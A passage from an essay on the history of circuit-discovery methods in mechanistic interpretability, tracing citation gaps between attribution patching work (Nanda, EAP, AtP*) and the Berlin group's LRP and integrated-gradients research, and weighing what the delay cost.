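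The papers differ in how fully they acknowledge earlier work. Hanna and colleagues are the most explicit, writing that attribution research "has already analyzed and improved upon a method very similar to EAP". Kramár and colleagues credit the first-order expansion jointly to Nanda and to two 2016 pruning papers, by Figurnov's group and Molchanov's. Syed and colleagues mention the head-pruning score of Michel and colleagues only as an efficient heuristic for finding circuits. They don't say that its formula is nearly the same as their own, although Arthur Conmy, one of the three authors, had shown this in his own paper earlier that year.

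This count excludes papers on feature circuits. Marks and colleagues cite integrated gradients, which they used. In their related work section, Ameisen and colleagues discuss patching, ACDC, attribution patching and learned masks but don't name LRP, though they may cite it elsewhere in the paper. They call freezing attention patterns a standard approach and refer readers to the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues.

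### What Nanda said about earlier work

Nanda calls his overview of related work "brief and incomplete". He mentions integrated gradients, a gradient method that he says is normally applied to inputs but transfers easily to a model's internals. He also mentions *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, because it studied hidden activations for their own sake instead of using them to draw a heat map over the input.

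Taken literally, Nanda's statement is fairly accurate: he said he had found nothing focused on using gradients to approximate the small, counterfactual changes of patching. Pruning researchers made a large change by setting units to zero, and so did Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje in 2018 by using a black image as the reference. The statement would be wrong if it covered every use of gradients to predict the effect of intervening on an internal unit, since Mozer and Smolensky had done that in 1988. Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, cited the pruning precedents from 2016 and 2019 in a March 2024 paper, so circuit researchers had filled in part of the history themselves within about two years of his project.

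The acknowledgements in Nanda's post matter more for the question of independence. He thanks Chris Olah for helping to spark the idea and for suggesting that he look at gradient-based approximations. Four years earlier, Olah had co-written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which multiplies hidden activations by their gradients. Nanda worked out the approximation to patching, but his work is connected to attribution research through Olah rather than through LRP.

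### Why the communities stayed apart

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that when Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any language conference. Saliency methods were also facing growing scepticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the original LRP paper among those methods, so LRP was part of the work that Olah's new term was meant to distinguish from circuits.

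When the circuit researchers turned to language models in 2021, they did not engage with the researchers already studying those models. Popular guides to the field, including some by Nanda, often start their language model reading with papers from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on these guides could easily miss the 2019 paper in which Voita and colleagues scored attention heads with LRP.

This history concerns language researchers in general, so it only indirectly explains the missing citations to the Berlin group. The scepticism was also partly deserved, because some LRP rules produce heat maps that hardly depend on the class. A circuit researcher who knew this in 2021 had a decent reason not to use LRP.

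Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper on unifying attribution describes a division by subject that probably had a similar effect. Someone looking for earlier ways to score an attention head would have had little reason to search for methods that score pixels.

Even so, a few people worked in both groups. Yonatan Belinkov, who has studied language representations since 2017, co-wrote both of the papers that brought integrated gradients into circuit discovery in March 2024. Can Rager co-wrote one of them, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, five months after co-writing the paper by Syed and colleagues, which doesn't cite integrated gradients. Elena Voita, who had used LRP on attention heads in 2019, published a circuit-finding method with Javier Ferrando in 2024.

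Money may also have been a factor. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's financial and social context now encourages language researchers to adopt the mechanistic label. Hanna and colleagues, who work at universities in Amsterdam and Haifa, acknowledge an OpenAI fellowship and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy.

### Citations from Berlin

Ali and colleagues couldn't have cited attribution patching in February 2022, because Nanda was only starting to work on it. Activation patching was available, but they didn't need it because they evaluated their scores by adding and removing inputs.

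Berlin researchers turned to circuits mainly in 2025, first with the pruning work of Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues in June and then with RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. RelP cites Nanda, Syed, Kramár, Conmy and Marks on circuits and attribution patching, and Bach, Montavon, Ali and Achtibat on LRP. None of the four papers above cites both LRP and attribution patching.

The paper is also evidence of personal contact between the two fields. Nanda is a co-author, and Farnoush Rezaei Jafari had partial support from MATS, a program that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say she completed foundational experiments during the program. But this contact wasn't the only reason the two literatures met. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time, so by then people outside the collaboration could also arrive at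 the idea.

### How long was the delay?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Sundararajan and colleagues publish integrated gradients as a repair for saturation |
| February 2022 | Ali and colleagues hold the normalization denominator constant |
| February–March 2022 | Nanda works on attribution patching at Anthropic |
| By 2023 | Nanda publishes the method and reports that normalization spoils some estimates |
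| October 2023 | Syed and colleagues find that levelling-off makes some edge scores too large |
| March 2024 | Hanna and colleagues and Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients; Kramár and colleagues repair saturated attention another way |
| 2025 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues test LRP rules against real patches |

Missed citations don't fully explain why it took three years, from 2022 to 2025, for the Berlin group's repair for normalization to be connected with Nanda's work on the problem. Nanda's write-up dates from 2023, but he did the work in the same weeks in which Ali and colleagues published the repair, so he could hardly have started from their paper. He left the project incomplete and wrote it up later in his own time, so that part of the delay had nothing to do with citations.

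By the time Nanda published, he could also fix this by holding the denominator constant. He explains how to do so without changing the model's code, by patching in factors saved from an earlier run. He had already done something similar when he scored connections between heads, dividing by a fixed factor.

The repair had been suggested but not tested. Kramár and colleagues repeated the suggestion in 2024 and thought it would probably help with the residual stream, but they left the experiment to future work. They were studying single heads and neurons, for which the repair matters less. Nanda already knew about the repair, but Ali and colleagues' proof and their results on nine datasets might have persuaded someone to test it sooner.

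RelP's other change to GPT-2 and Pythia, the identity rule for activation functions, is a better candidate for something lost through the citation gaps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit this rule to a paper on explaining Mamba, a newer type of language model, that three of LRP's Berlin developers wrote with Rezaei Jafari. But the idea follows from LRP's basic rule of 2015. None of the four attribution patching papers proposes the identity rule. Nobody has tested RelP's two changes separately, so the effect of leaving this one out is unknown.

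The saturation problem took much less time to fix. Syed and colleagues plotted curves for their worst edges, and the average slope of such a curve gives the exact effect. This already suggested using integrated gradients, but they turned to ACDC instead. Five months later, Hanna and colleagues were averaging gradients.

### Less accurate estimates

RelP's most consistent gains over attribution patching were for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP layers, where researchers least need a shortcut. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers, so patching each one at each of the 14 tokens of the John and Mary sentence takes only 168 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues advise researchers to consider ordinary patching for whole layers, and Nanda had warned that his estimates were poor for large activations, so anyone who followed their advice would have lost little.

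The argument is weaker for large models. The number of layers times the number of tokens grows quickly on long prompts, and in GPT-2 Large even the estimates for attention outputs were poor until RelP. The argument also doesn't apply to edges, which are too numerous to patch one by one.

The damage was clearest in the edges. On subject-verb agreement, EAP selected many heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues removed these heads because they receive only counterfactual values and contribute nothing. This left no edges in EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits and reduced its 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges, while EAP-IG's 1,000-edge circuit kept 916.

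The original evaluation could easily miss this failure, one of EAP's worst. Syed and colleagues had compared EAP's edges with hand-found circuits, without checking whether the circuits EAP found worked. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still be unfaithful. Syed and colleagues' comparison had been the main evidence for EAP for about five months.

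### Extra computation

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EAP takes the equivalent of about 4 forward passes per prompt pair, and EAP-IG with five steps takes about 17. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small takes one forward pass per edge. That makes EAP roughly 8,000 times as fast as real patching, and EAP-IG about 1,900 times as fast. The extra steps matter when searching a large model over thousands of prompts, but they use up only a small part of the computation that EAP saves.

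These steps also didn't result from circuit researchers ignoring attribution research. They borrowed an attribution method that needed more computation than an alternative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found about equally faithful feature circuits with the other method, using a tenth of the backward passes. Had Marks and colleagues known this in 2024, they could have avoided most of their backward passes through a model with 70 million parameters.

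### Repeated diagnosis

Three groups separately worked out what normalization does to a gradient score. Ali and colleagues calculated the lost relevance, and Nanda derived the missing gradient component. Both results express the same fact, and Nanda said he found its consequences surprising. Kramár and colleagues later compared the two ways of handling the denominator. Their comparison was new, because conservation doesn't determine which version better predicts the effect of a patch.

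Kramár and colleagues also found a fix for saturated attention that they might not have reached by borrowing. They don't cite integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, and their fix in AtP* needs no steps along a path. Borrowing AttnLRP's softmax rule, published the same year, would have kept the fault that AtP* removes.

A few researchers spent some time duplicating analysis of this kind. That probably did less harm than the months in which people used scores without knowing where the scores failed.

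### Was any published circuit wrong as a result?

None of the papers discussed here reports a published circuit that was wrong because of a gradient estimate that LRP or integrated gradients would have corrected. Researchers found the best-known circuits, for indirect object identification, greater-than and docstrings, by hand using real interventions. Syed and colleagues scored EAP against those circuits and didn't present its output as a discovery about the model. Hanna and colleagues got the empty subject-verb circuits in a test and reported them as a failure.

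The finding by Marks and colleagues that neuron circuits need far more nodes than feature circuits comes closest to a wrong conclusion. Better scores alone didn't change it, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported much the same numbers with RelP. It changed mainly because Arora and colleagues counted different activations as neurons.

The lack of known errors is weak evidence that there were none, because researchers are unlikely to patch a component that wrongly scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers can check only the highest-scoring of these. To show that a circuit was wrong, someone would have to repeat the search with more accurate scores and find that the explanation of the behaviour changed, not just the list of components.

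### The cost to attribution researchers

Attribution researchers were already using interventions on inputs in 2015, with pixel flipping, and added infidelity in 2019. Also in 2019, Yeom and colleagues used LRP scores to choose which internal filters to remove. But the field was late to use interventions to check the score of each internal component. Other researchers had applied activation patching to neural networks by 2020, while Berlin researchers didn't publish a systematic comparison of LRP scores with patching until 2025. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that earlier work on LRP rules dealt with inputs and that systematic studies of internal layers remain limited.

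This gap may have done more harm than the one in the other direction. LRP researchers had many propagation rules and no agreed way to choose between them, beyond asking users which explanation they understood best. Patching would have given them another standard, at least for anyone who wanted to know what a component does in the forward pass. They would have learned much earlier that the best rule varies with the model and the type of component. Patching wouldn't have settled everything, since a patch's effect depends on the replacement value and some users of heat maps want something other than a prediction.

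The record on learned features is mixed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained, which suggests that the Berlin group was following in this area. But they also cite a 2024 paper by Pattarawat Chormai, Montavon, Müller and a colleague that disentangles explanations by finding relevant subspaces of a network's activations. These subspaces are a learned alternative to single neurons, developed within attribution research. The method looks for directions that matter to a prediction, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a general dictionary of features.

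### The case that little was lost

Nanda presented attribution patching as a "useful but flawed exploratory technique" for generating hypotheses that researchers would then test by other means. He argued that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails, for example when two features matter only in combination. He also invited others to look for cases where it misses important components. Kramár and colleagues did so and added a way to estimate the size of what remained undetected. When researchers use a score as a first filter, a better one saves some time but rarely changes their conclusions.

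But people didn't always use it that way. Kramár and colleagues themselves say that researchers may skip the check with real patches if false positives don't matter to them. EAP picks all of its edges by score and patches none of them individually. Without that check, the quality of the estimate determines the circuit, and the earlier literature on how such estimates fail would have been more useful.

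Deriving the method independently also had some value. A researcher who began with LRP might have spent time preserving its conservation property, which circuit discovery doesn't need. Nanda began with activation patching, which made it natural to measure errors, look for missed components and recompute attention weights exactly.

Dates and reference lists can't show what would have happened if the groups had read each other earlier. An author may have read a paper without citing it, and researchers who know a rule may not think to try it on a new problem. Berlin researchers knew their own rules, and Nanda's post was public by 2023, but even they didn't combine the two until 2025.
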